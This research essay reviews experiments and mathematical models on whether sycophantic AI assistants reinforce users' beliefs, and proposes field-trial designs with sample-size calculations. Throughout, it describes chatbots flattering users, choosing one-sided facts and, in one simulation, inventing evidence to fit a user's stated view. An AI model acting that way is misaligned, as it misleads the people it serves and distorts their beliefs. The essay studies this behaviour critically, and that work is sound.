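*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart that appeared online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. The 438 participants each picked a relationship problem that bothered them and discussed it with a chatbot that affirmed their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with no special instructions. People liked the affirming chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more thoughtful messages. The popular model scored close to the affirming chatbot on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought.

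This is good evidence that a default assistant feels agreeable to people with relationship problems. We can learn little from it about what the assistant does to their beliefs, because Lee reports no measure of belief change. How much people like an assistant isn't a good substitute, because Rathje and colleagues found that enjoyment comes from validation, while one-sided facts reinforce beliefs. A default assistant could therefore be as enjoyable as the affirming chatbot but reinforce beliefs much less. The two may also differ in how much people like them, because an experiment with three groups of about 146 people would often miss a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation.

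*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* measured something closer to belief, using a reasoning puzzle with a correct answer. According to a newsletter, Dewey Labs' *Why Does AI Always Agree With You*, its 557 participants did no better with standard ChatGPT than with a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic. Only 5.9% found the correct answer, compared with 29.5% of those who had an unbiased assistant. Default agreement therefore did about as much harm on this puzzle as instructed agreement. But participants had formed their hypotheses minutes earlier and had no attachment to them. Developers also have little reason to train an assistant to be even-handed about a puzzle, whereas OpenAI's chief executive says that ChatGPT should take a middle position on politics by default.

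Particle.news reports that Rathje and colleagues' agreeable chatbots raised the extremity and certainty of users' political views more than their other chatbots did, including the one without instructions. If that is right, an ordinary GPT model reinforces political opinions less than one told to agree, as one would expect from a developer's efforts at balance. Particle.news is a weak source for a point this important, though. The comparison also doesn't show whether the ordinary model reinforced opinions at all, which would require comparing its users with those who talked about cats and dogs.

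*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* has the best design for isolating the default product's effect. It randomly assigned people to no conversation, a conversation with a baseline chatbot, or a conversation with a chatbot that had the same instructions plus encouragement to help the person feel confident in the way they were leaning. Half of the chatbots ran on GPT-4o and half on the newer GPT-5.2. People talked for two and a half to four minutes about a decision, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger, and the suggested opening message told the chatbot which way they were leaning. The paper presents its results as a reason to worry less. The decisions were real, which is better than asking people how right they feel. But how much money to give away is a matter of preference, so a chatbot that supports someone's choice may not be agreeing inappropriately.

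In Cheng and colleagues' imagined quarrels, the agreeing replies were GPT-4o's own answers to the posts, which the team had not asked it to slant. The results therefore show the effect of text from a default model, but only for four quarrels that the researchers chose because GPT-4o had taken the wrong side. In the live chat, the agreeable chatbot had instructions, but it endorsed users about as often as commercial models did. This makes the agreeing half of the experiment fairly realistic, although the chatbot may have differed from those models in how strongly it agreed and how much it left out. The disapproving half, in which a chatbot treats everything the user did as unacceptable, resembles no product on the market.

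Together, these comparisons make it likely that default assistants behave much like instructed ones when people bring them personal problems, but they don't establish this for politics. Default assistants can shift political opinions in other ways. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) reports that plain chatbot summaries of historical events influenced people's social and political views. But a summary that reads the same for everyone has the same slant for everyone, so it doesn't create a personalised echo chamber.

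"Default" also covers less in the laboratory than in ordinary use, since none of these accounts describes a chatbot that had information about its users from earlier conversations. In the memory experiments, a short user profile made several models noticeably more agreeable, so the landlord's own assistant may behave more like the instructed chatbots than one without memory does. The effects were measured in single conversations, except in a few longer studies such as *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, part of which lasted three weeks.

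### From quarrels to political beliefs

Becoming surer that you were right to leave a friend at the airport is belief reinforcement in a sense, but it may be a poor guide to what would happen to your opinion of rent caps. When a landlord tells an assistant about a row with his tenant over a broken boiler, the assistant has only his version of events. No newspaper has covered the row, and he may not have made up his mind about it. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts so that people's judgements could move. The landlord has held his opinion of rent caps for years, has often heard it attacked, and shares it with most of the landlords he knows, so an assistant's agreement is a much smaller part of what he has to go on.

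*Generative Echo Chamber?*, the earlier experiment on health care, student debt and sanctuary cities, suggests that the difference is large. In that experiment, opinion shifts differed by only 0.19 points on a six-point scale between people whose chatbot shared their political view and people whose chatbot opposed it. The gap in Cheng and colleagues' live chat was 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and measured opinions differently, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a fivefold gap.

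The quarrel experiments may be more useful for understanding how agreement affects political beliefs than for estimating the size of the effect. In both quarrels and politics, people failed to recognise agreement as bias, the content of a reply mattered more than its style, and the replies that made people surer of themselves left out the other side. This gives some reason to expect that a political assistant that omits opposing arguments will also reinforce beliefs.

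In one respect, a quarrel resembles a personalised echo chamber more closely than most political tests do, because either party might ask an assistant about it. If a tenant and a landlord each describe their row over the boiler and each hear that they behaved reasonably, the assistant has given opposite verdicts on the same event, and both may be less willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues' results make this plausible, but they studied only one side of each quarrel. They also didn't ask whether people who feel vindicated in a dispute with a tenant or a landlord go on to think differently about tenants, landlords or the laws that govern them.

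## Whether reinforcement builds up over repeated use

Most experiments on assistants agreeing with users measured the effect of one conversation, but someone who talks to an assistant every evening has hundreds a year. The worry is that each conversation makes the next more one-sided.

1. The assistant agrees with the landlord, and he enjoys it.
2. He comes back more often and asks about more things.
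3. The assistant learns more about him.
4. It uses what it has learned to agree with him more, which makes him surer of his views and starts the loop again.

There is good evidence that people enjoy agreement. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that was neutral and one that challenged them. Of the participants, 54.6% chose to continue with the one that agreed. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

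Whether enjoyment brings people back is less clear. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared assistants with different levels of sycophancy. On a five-point scale, people rated the most objective one 3.66 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47. Yet they exchanged about as many messages with the objective one (3.57 per discussion) as with the sycophantic one (3.28). However, conversation length in a study is only a rough guide to whether someone would return the next day.

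Memory features let an assistant learn more about a returning user, but it is doubtful that its agreement keeps growing as a result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inappropriate agreement rose when models received a user's profile, but did not keep rising as the share of personal conversation grew. An assistant might therefore become more agreeable once, when it first learns who the user is, and then stay about the same.

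A shorter version of the loop can happen within an evening and needs no memory. *Generative Echo Chamber?* suggested that one-sided answers can lead people to ask one-sided questions, which bring more one-sided answers.

People and AI systems can amplify each other's errors. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in which interacting with a biased AI made participants more biased, and did so more than interacting with other people. The experiments did not concern sycophancy, so they show that a feedback loop can form, but not that an AI's agreement with its user drives one.

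### How true facts can mislead a careful person

Suppose the landlord thinks there is a 60% chance that the rent cap will reduce building, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. He asks the assistant about it and gets five true facts, all supporting his view. He thinks each one is twice as likely to turn up if he is right as if he is wrong, so each one doubles his odds.

$$1.5 \times 2^5 = 48 \qquad\qquad \frac{48}{48 + 1} \approx 0.98$$

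He is now 98% sure. His arithmetic is correct, but he has treated the five facts as a fair sample of the evidence. Economists have studied rent control for decades, so an assistant looking for five facts against it can probably find them whether or not this cap would reduce building. If it would have found five either way, finding them is not evidence about this cap, and he should stay at 60%.

Even a slight suspicion that the assistant selects facts to please the user should make a run of supporting facts much less persuasive. A fair assistant would produce five supporting facts in a row about 13% of the time if the user is right and 0.4% of the time if he is wrong, whereas an assistant that selects only supporting facts would produce them every time. An unbroken run is therefore itself a sign of selection. If the user initially thinks there is a 10% chance of selection, he should end up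 76% confident that he is right. If he initially puts that chance at 50%, he should end up 63% confident.

### A proof and a number puzzle

Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths make a more general version of this argument in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their model, a person has seen a little evidence and tells the assistant one of several possible explanations for it, choosing likelier ones more often. A fair assistant would respond with more real-world examples, and the person would gradually approach the truth. A sycophantic assistant produces examples that would be typical if the person's explanation were correct, and the person mistakes them for real-world evidence.

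The proof shows that people in this position get no closer to the truth on average. If 60 out of 100 people tell the assistant that rent caps reduce building and 40 say they don't, then after enough examples about 60 are nearly certain of the first view and about 40 of the second. The group's average belief hasn't moved, but the two camps are much further apart. The only mistake people make in the model is to think that the examples don't depend on what they said. They aren't gullible and don't want to be flattered.

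Batista and Griffiths tested this with the reasoning puzzle mentioned earlier, which 557 people attempted. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" will feel surer after seeing 8-10-12 and less sure after 2-8-14. The table gives the results for four ways of choosing the sequences.

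| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as much harm as one told to agree, but it raised confidence by only about 5 points. The difference in confidence between its users and people shown random sequences arose mostly because the random sequences made people far less sure. The ordinary chatbot therefore did harm mainly by not showing people anything that would make them doubt their guesses. Dropout may have distorted the comparison a little, since 16.1% of the people shown random sequences gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses.

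The chatbot designed to contradict people led fewer of them to the rule than the random list did. Constant objection is also a biased form of selection, which matters for designing a better assistant.

The typical participant finished in 5.4 minutes, so the puzzle tests whether reinforcement starts but gives little evidence of whether it continues for months. Batista and Griffiths are also unsure how the result carries over to politics. Political opinions are harder to shift than guesses about numbers, but developers may have trained assistants especially hard not to offend anyone about politics.

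### The MIT model of spiralling

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated the feedback loop between a user and a sycophantic chatbot over a long conversation. A Bayesian revises beliefs by the rules of probability. The user begins 50% sure of a claim, and each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70% sure that the claim is true, she says it is true 70% of the time.
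2. The assistant looks at two new pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. On some rounds it is impartial and reports one of the two at random. On the others it is sycophantic and reports whatever would best support the opinion she has just voiced, inventing the evidence if necessary.
4. She revises her belief, on the assumption that the assistant is always impartial.

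Each report multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5. To become 99% sure of the wrong answer, she needs 12 more reports in its favour than against it. The team ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how many users ever reached that level of certainty.

Almost no users ended up believing the false opinion when the assistant was impartial. The rate was already significantly higher when the assistant was sycophantic on only 10% of rounds, and it reached half when the assistant was sycophantic on every round. The rate can't go much beyond half in this set-up because the assistant amplifies whichever opinion the user voices early on, and half of the users start with the true one.

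Even the most sycophantic assistant misled only half of the users, and Chandra and colleagues report that users who started out leaning towards the truth spiralled less often. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* is therefore wrong to describe this research as proof that the spiral is "structurally guaranteed", however sceptical the user is at first.

The paper then tests two remedies. The first is an assistant that can report only true evidence but still picks the piece that suits the user. It causes fewer spirals than an assistant that can invent things, but more than an impartial one. The second is a user who knows that the assistant may be sycophantic and tries to judge from its answers how sycophantic it is. She spirals much less often, but when the assistant is sycophantic between 10% and 50% of the time, she still spirals more often than she would with an impartial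 one. Above 50%, the flattery is so obvious that she learns to ignore it.

An assistant that sometimes objects helps a trusting user, but its occasional objections can make its agreement more believable to a wary one. True but selectively chosen facts were also more dangerous to the wary user than made-up claims, because the selection is harder to spot.

The paper's title makes the result for informed users sound worse than it is. Probability theory implies that a user who starts out 50% confident and correctly understands the ways the assistant might behave has at most about a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The large effects therefore occur in users who are wrong about the assistant. Chandra and colleagues reply, in effect, that a small rate still matters when a billion people use these products.

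Real assistants are hard to place on the model's scale. The paper puts them at 50% to 70%, based on a benchmark of medical and mathematical questions. Batista and Griffiths cite the same benchmark, and report that the models tested behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but gave up a correct answer in only 14.7%. The benchmark also measures whether assistants change an answer when a user objects, which is different from choosing which facts to mention.

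The model also leaves out much of how people discuss an issue. In it, the user hears only from the assistant, never forgets anything, and discusses the same claim a hundred times in a row, which few landlords would do when talking about rent caps.

### What breaks the loop

Whether reinforcement builds up should depend heavily on the user's other sources of information. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a later mathematical model in which the user has two stable states, one of them delusional, and genuine outside information can dislodge the false belief.

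In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. Chatbots that argued for a theory increased people's belief in it, but later corrections reversed the effect. Instructing these chatbots to give only accurate information made them much less persuasive.

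That is more encouraging than Chandra and colleagues' result with a truthful assistant, and I think the subject explains much of the difference.

Few facts support a typical conspiracy theory, so an assistant that has to be accurate soon runs out of them. But many facts support each side of the argument about rent caps, so the landlord's assistant could keep selecting from them for a long time.

Knowing about a bias also helps. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 percentage points or more. But people may be less wary of an assistant that agrees with them than of one that tries to change their minds. Chandra and colleagues mention two users with well-publicised delusions who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them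 but carried on. They also cite studies in which some people noticed flattery and didn't mind it.

### Repetition and forgetting

The effects of repeated conversations build up only if some of the effect of each conversation remains when the next one begins. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an effect of 12.9 percentage points had shrunk to 1.9 points when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026.

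If every conversation moves a person by an amount $s$, and a fraction $r$ of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation, the total levels off at

$$\frac{s}{1 - r}$$

Suppose each conversation moves the landlord 1 point further against the cap, and 40% of any shift remains after a month. If he discusses the cap once a month, his view levels off about 1.7 points from where it started. If he discusses it every week, and the shift fades at a steady rate, his view levels off about 5 points from where it started. How often he raises the subject therefore matters as much as how strongly each conversation affects him.

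Both figures could be too high or too low. The landlord's fifth conversation will probably move him less than the first, because he has heard the arguments before. But the two studies measured persuasion towards a position the researchers chose, and a shift towards his own side may last longer if his friends and his newspaper keep repeating the same views. Information saved by a platform can also preserve the change. On X, users kept the accounts they had followed, and an assistant might save a note of his hardened opinion.

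### Trials that lasted weeks

The longest experiment so far tried to change people's views rather than reinforce them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

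Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation came last, so its effect had less time to fade. If it faded as fast as the effects in the two persuasion studies, about 0.05 to 0.15 standard deviations would remain after a month or more, which is still larger than the covert effect but much closer to it.

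Over two months, the deliberately slanted chatbot changed people's opinions very little, which is strong evidence against the view that slanted answers slowly shift opinions in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument about politics. The same reasoning applies to experiments in which researchers tell people to discuss gun control with an agreeable chatbot.

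But the result doesn't settle whether the effects of agreement build up, because arguing against a view differs from reinforcing it. People who hear agreement tend to think the assistant unbiased and ask it more one-sided questions. An opposing chatbot never starts this cycle, and people may resist its counterarguments or change the subject. Reinforcement could also have a weaker effect than opposition, since the landlord already knows most of the arguments on his own side. The comparison also doesn't show how the unmodified chatbot affected people's views over the eight weeks, because everyone in the experiment used a chatbot.

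Ibrahim and colleagues varied agreement itself in a three-week trial, assigning 1,364 Americans to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations where the user might be making a mistake, so that agreement could do harm.

People's certainty in their own perspective stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. Those with the agreeable chatbot were no more certain than those with the neutral one, but they were more certain than those with the challenging one. The agreeable chatbot also didn't make people less intellectually humble or more inclined to rate themselves above average. By contrast, Rathje and colleagues found that one agreeable conversation about politics raised both certainty and self-regard.

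Participants increasingly felt that the chatbot understood them, and this feeling grew faster with the agreeable version. By the end, people using that version were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The trial therefore supports the part of the reinforcement loop in which agreement makes people keener to come back, but not the part in which they grow more certain of their views.

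This trial is the most relevant one available, but it could easily have missed the kind of build-up that matters for politics. Participants chose from 16 topics, so many of them probably never discussed the same question often enough for agreement to accumulate. The chatbot forgot everything between conversations, so it could not learn about the user from one to the next. The researchers also paid people to complete all 12 sessions, so the trial shows what people felt inclined to do but not whether they would have returned unpaid.

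### Delusional spirals

After long conversations with chatbots, some people have come to believe that they had made a historic discovery or that the chatbot was conscious. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported such harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and the users and chatbots often developed the delusions together.

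These cases show that an extreme form of the loop is possible, but not how common it is, because the researchers found participants through a support group, press coverage and appeals for volunteers who felt harmed. They also didn't compare the participants with people who talked to chatbots just as much and stayed well, and whose chatbots may have flattered them just as often.

Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, caution that the evidence consists mainly of media stories and case reports, and that nobody has established that chatbots cause psychosis. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure includes people who would have been ill anyway, so it doesn't measure how many delusions ChatGPT caused.

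The cases are a poor guide to political opinions in any event. Someone who believes they have discovered a new law of physics may have told only the chatbot, so nobody else has had a chance to object, whereas the landlord has often heard people attack his views on rent caps.

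## How field studies could measure belief reinforcement in assistants

Neither of the two earlier trials of repeated use followed people while an assistant agreed with them, kept its memory of earlier conversations and answered whatever they chose to ask. The three-week trial of agreeable chatbots wiped the chatbot's memory after every conversation, and the eight-week trial tested a chatbot that argued against people. Researchers who study feeds have run experiments on people during ordinary use, and most of their methods would also work for assistants.

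### Six designs

The table uses the four links from the start of the argument: (1) training on approval makes assistants agree with users more, (2) this agreement makes answers differ between users, (3) the answers strengthen users' beliefs, and (4) this effect lasts or grows.

| Design | What researchers vary | What they record | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company assigns model versions | How much training rewards approval | Chats, return visits, opinions | 1–4 |
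| Research interface or browser extension | How far answers agree with the user | Chats, opinions | 2–4 |
| Memory on or off | Whether the assistant has a record of the user | Answers to fixed questions, opinions | 2–4 |
| Payment to start | When a non-user begins | Opinions before and after | 3, 4 |
| Donated logs and surveys | Nothing | Chats, ratings of answers, opinions | Correlations only |
| Replayed history | The views in a user's past messages | Answers to fixed questions | 2 |

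Only a company can easily test the whole chain from training to users' beliefs on its own product, because it controls the training. It could train two versions of a model that differ only in the weight given to thumbs-up clicks, randomly assign consenting users to one or the other, and survey both groups for months. OpenAI already compares usage patterns when it tries a new model on some of its users, so the main addition would be questions about people's opinions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) shows that a month-long trial is practical. It asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. But it varied the type of chatbot and the topic of conversation, and measured outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence, so it doesn't show how agreement affects beliefs. A trial on existing users would miss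 any effects that years of agreement had already had on them.

Outside researchers can build their own chat product instead. In *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, an earlier account of the imitation-YouTube experiments, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) explain why they varied the recommendations but let viewers choose their videos. Persuasion experiments usually show everyone in a group the same film, which measures its effect on the whole population, including people who would never choose to watch it. On a real platform, people's tastes and the algorithm's recommendations affect each other. In a chat version, the landlord would ask whatever he liked, and researchers would vary only how far the answers agreed with him.

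A browser extension would let people keep their usual assistant. It would intercept each answer before it appeared and pass it to a second model, which would remove unwarranted agreement or add an important point the answer had left out. The three-week trial, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a similar step to make its neutral chatbot, because ordinary models tend to agree with users even when not instructed to. But the company's record of the conversation would still contain the original answer, so the assistant might refer to something the user never saw. An extension would also miss conversations in the phone app. Because the researchers set the level of agreement themselves, neither method shows whether training on approval produces that agreement.

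A field study could have participants switch off an assistant's memory, which needs no new software. *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes a trial in which some of the 700 users turned off personalisation for two weeks. Its outcomes included political polarisation. In a similar trial of assistants, participants would also ask a few fixed questions from their own accounts and send in the answers. The list would have to be short, because Wang and colleagues stopped at 13 prompts after people dropped out of longer surveys.

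The memory switch has two weaknesses. Users know that memory is off and may miss it, and the assistant still adapts to what they say within each chat. There may also be little relevant memory to switch off. Garimella examined about 1,200 donated ChatGPT histories in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* and found saved memories for 766 people. About 65% of the memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. Garimella suggests writing controlled memory profiles and asking the same questions with each. That would test more cleanly whether answers differ, but it couldn't measure changes in belief because it involves no real users.

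Paying non-users to start is the best way to deal with earlier exposure, which may explain why switching off X's algorithm had no detectable effect on existing users' opinions. In a 2024 field experiment, Chmel, Kim and colleagues encouraged young Americans to start following particular creators on social media, and randomly offered some of them money to do so. Researchers could do the same with an assistant, having half of the participants start now and the other half two months later. Comparing the two groups would measure the effect of the whole product, including habits and memories that outlast a single chat. It couldn't separate the effect of agreement from that of everything else an assistant does, and people who have avoided assistants until now may respond to them differently from everyone else.

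Donated chat logs show what people discuss with assistants. Dash and colleagues recruited people with at least 100 ChatGPT conversations over at least 90 days. Their donated exports include the date of each message, the model that answered it and a list of the answers the user had rated, so researchers could check whether people give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. If the donors also answered a monthly survey, researchers could see whether one-sided conversations came before or after a change of opinion. The order wouldn't prove cause, because a user might read an angry article, ask the assistant loaded questions that evening and report a stronger opinion the next week. Sudden model updates offer a better comparison because users don't choose when they happen.

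The last design adapts the counterfactual bots from the YouTube audit. Researchers would take a consenting landlord's chat history and replay it from two new accounts, one with his original messages and one with only his opinions reversed. Both accounts would then ask the same neutral questions. This gives the simulated user a real person's mixture of recipes, work emails and occasional politics. But unlike a video, which is the same on every viewing, an assistant writes a new answer each time, so the landlord's next message may no longer make sense as a reply. Researchers would have to rewrite some of his messages or keep only those that open a new chat. Bots also have no beliefs, so the design can test only the second link.

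### An eight-week trial

A trial could combine several of these designs to test agreement and memory together. Researchers would train two versions of the same open model. Both versions' rewards would include user approval, but the low-agreement version's reward would also subtract a penalty for unwarranted agreement, as Shapira and colleagues propose. That version should still agree when the user is right, and give the other side when the evidence is mixed.

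The researchers recruit people who already discuss public issues with an assistant, with equal numbers on each side of each issue they plan to measure. They randomly assign each person to one of four groups: high or low agreement, with memory on or off. Participants then use the assistant for whatever they like for eight weeks.

1. Before the trial, participants answer two surveys a week apart. For each issue they give their position and how certain they are.
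2. Every week, the software makes a private copy of each person's assistant, including any memory, and asks it the same neutral questions. The user doesn't see the answers, and the copy is then deleted.
3. Participants repeat the survey after four weeks and after eight.
4. They answer it once more a month after they stop using the assistant.

The weekly copies show whether the answers differ with users' views, and the surveys show whether those views get stronger. If the gap between the high and low groups is larger at eight weeks than at four, the effect is growing. The last survey shows how much of the effect remains.

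The researchers also need to check that training changed how much the assistant agrees with people, not just how excited it sounds. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* has people rate a chatbot separately on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In its test of chatbots built to be more or less sycophantic, the two kinds differed by 2.17 standard deviations on uncritical agreement but only 0.46 on excitement. People who rated a chatbot as more excited were also more inclined to use it, so a more excited version could affect beliefs by getting people to chat more, even if it agreed no more often.

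### Measuring movement towards a person's own side

Belief reinforcement has a different direction for each person, so the outcome has to take account of where each person started. If $y_0$ is someone's position before the trial and $y_1$ their position afterwards, the directional change is

$$D = s\,(y_1 - y_0)$$

where $s$ is +1 for people who began above the midpoint of the scale and −1 for those who began below it. On the rent-cap scale, a landlord who moves from +4 to +5 scores +1, and so does a tenant who moves from −4 to −5, although their average left-right shift is zero.

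The directional measure also cancels out a shift that everyone shares, but only if both sides count equally. If the assistant moves everyone one point against the cap, landlords score +1 and tenants score −1. In a sample with 60% landlords, the average is +0.2, which looks like reinforcement. Recruiting or weighting the two sides equally removes this error. People who begin at the midpoint have no side and need a separate analysis. People who begin at the end of the scale can't move further out, which is one reason to ask about certainty as well.

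Regression to the mean is a more serious problem, as it was in Hruschka and Appel's experiments. People who give an unusually extreme answer one week tend to give a milder one later, even if nobody tries to persuade them. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint, and answers eight weeks apart correlate at 0.8. People then move, on average, a fifth of the way back towards the midpoint. The average person starts about 0.8 standard deviations from it, so the average directional change is −0.16 standard deviations with no assistant involved.

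The invented results below include this drift. They show the average directional change in standard deviations.

| | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| High agreement | −0.11 | −0.01 |

Every group seems to have become more moderate. But the high-agreement assistant left people 0.05 more extreme than the low-agreement one with memory off, and 0.15 more extreme with memory on. The main effect of agreement is the average of these two differences, 0.10, and the interaction is the amount memory adds to that effect, also 0.10. A before-and-after study of the high-agreement assistant alone would have reported that it made people more moderate.

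Random assignment deals with most of this, because the drift is the same in every group. The second survey before the trial also helps. Researchers can use the first survey to decide which side a person is on and measure change from the second, so a freak answer in the first doesn't become the baseline.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* comes close to this definition because its AI had instructions to strengthen or weaken each participant's stated view. On issues including housing, the conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and there was no evidence that the AI strengthened them. Rathje and colleagues, however, found that agreeable chatbots strengthened political views. Because these findings conflict, a trial has to be large enough for a null result to count as evidence against reinforcement.

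### How many people the trial needs

Researchers usually choose a sample that gives them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size, if it exists, at the standard threshold for statistical significance. For a main effect of $d$ standard deviations, with half of the participants in each condition, the total is

$$N = \frac{4\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For an effect of 0.1, the formula gives about 3,100 people in all, which is enough to test whether the high-agreement assistant reinforces beliefs more than the low-agreement one, averaged over memory on and off.

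An interaction is harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences, each estimated from only half the sample. The 4 in the formula becomes 16, so detecting an interaction of 0.1 requires about 12,500 people.

A good baseline measure reduces the sample needed. If people's scores before and after the trial correlate at $r$, adjusting for the earlier scores multiplies the required sample by $1 - r^2$. With a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier is 0.36, so the sample falls from 12,500 to about 4,500. Asking several questions per issue helps to achieve a correlation this high. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, for example, measured each attitude with three items on a scale from 0 to 100.

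But the correlation has to hold for directional scores, which are harder to predict than left-right scores because much of the usual correlation comes from people staying on the same side. With the same bell curve as before, a left-right correlation of 0.8 falls to about 0.63 when researchers score everybody by distance towards their own side. Detecting the interaction then takes about 7,600 people, so 4,500 is enough only with a very good measure.

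Some participants will also drop out. In the three-week trial, 15.7% of those with a chatbot did not complete all 12 sessions. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 5,400 people to finish with 4,500. Paying them that trial's median of $12 an hour for an hour a week would cost roughly half a million dollars, before any computing. The three-week trial had 1,364 people in four groups. If the groups were equal in size, a comparison between two of them could reliably detect a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations without a baseline measure, or 0.13 with a very good one, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.1.

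### Difficulties particular to assistants

Few chats are political, which may be the largest obstacle. If agreement moves people by 0.1 standard deviations when they discuss the rent cap, but only a fifth of participants discuss it, the average effect is 0.02 and the trial needs 25 times as many participants. Researchers can select people who are likely to discuss politics before the trial, for instance from donated logs, and measure their opinions on the issues they already discuss. The selection has to happen beforehand because an agreeable assistant may itself encourage people to raise a subject, which would bias an analysis of only those who raised it during the trial. Researchers could instead ask everyone to discuss the cap once a week, but then the trial would no longer show what happens in ordinary use.

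An assistant writes each answer afresh, so a landlord assigned to the high-agreement version may not hear much agreement. The researchers have to store every answer and compare the groups as assigned, regardless of how much agreement each person heard. Comparing people who heard a lot of agreement with people who heard little would partly mean comparing people who ask different questions.

A company may also replace the model halfway through a trial, so that participants use one product in the first month and another in the second. The three-week trial avoided this by using a dated version of GPT-4o. The drawback is that participants may find a fixed version worse than the model on their phone and switch back. If a tenth of each memory group effectively used the other group's setting, a true effect of 0.1 would appear as 0.08, and the trial would need over 50% more participants. In Gauthier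 and colleagues' experiment on X, about 85% of participants said they had mostly kept to the feed they were paid to use.

Private logs contain much more than politics. Researchers can limit what they see by scoring the conversations on the participant's own device, so that only the topic, date and lean of each answer leave it. However, nobody can later check a doubtful score against the text.

The scores usually come from another language model, and Batzner and colleagues list that model's biases among the weaknesses of this method. A grader trained on people's approval may score a courteous one-sided answer as balanced. If it misses half of the lean in every answer, the measured difference between the two versions will be half the true one. Asking users wouldn't solve this, since people in Rathje and colleagues' experiments considered agreeable chatbots unbiased. It would be better to have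 one rater from each side of the issue score a sample of answers, without knowing who received them, and to use those ratings to correct the automatic scores. A biased grader would distort the evidence on whether answers differ, but not the surveys of people's beliefs.

### What access researchers have

Researchers can already use donated chat logs, interfaces they build themselves and the settings that products offer to everyone. They need a company's agreement to assign its users to different models. The terms of Meta's 2020 election project, which protected the academics' right to publish, are a reasonable template for such an agreement. A company could also contract outside evaluators. A contract that covered only the model would let them audit its answers, but to study users' beliefs they would need random assignment of users, surveys and the right to publish.

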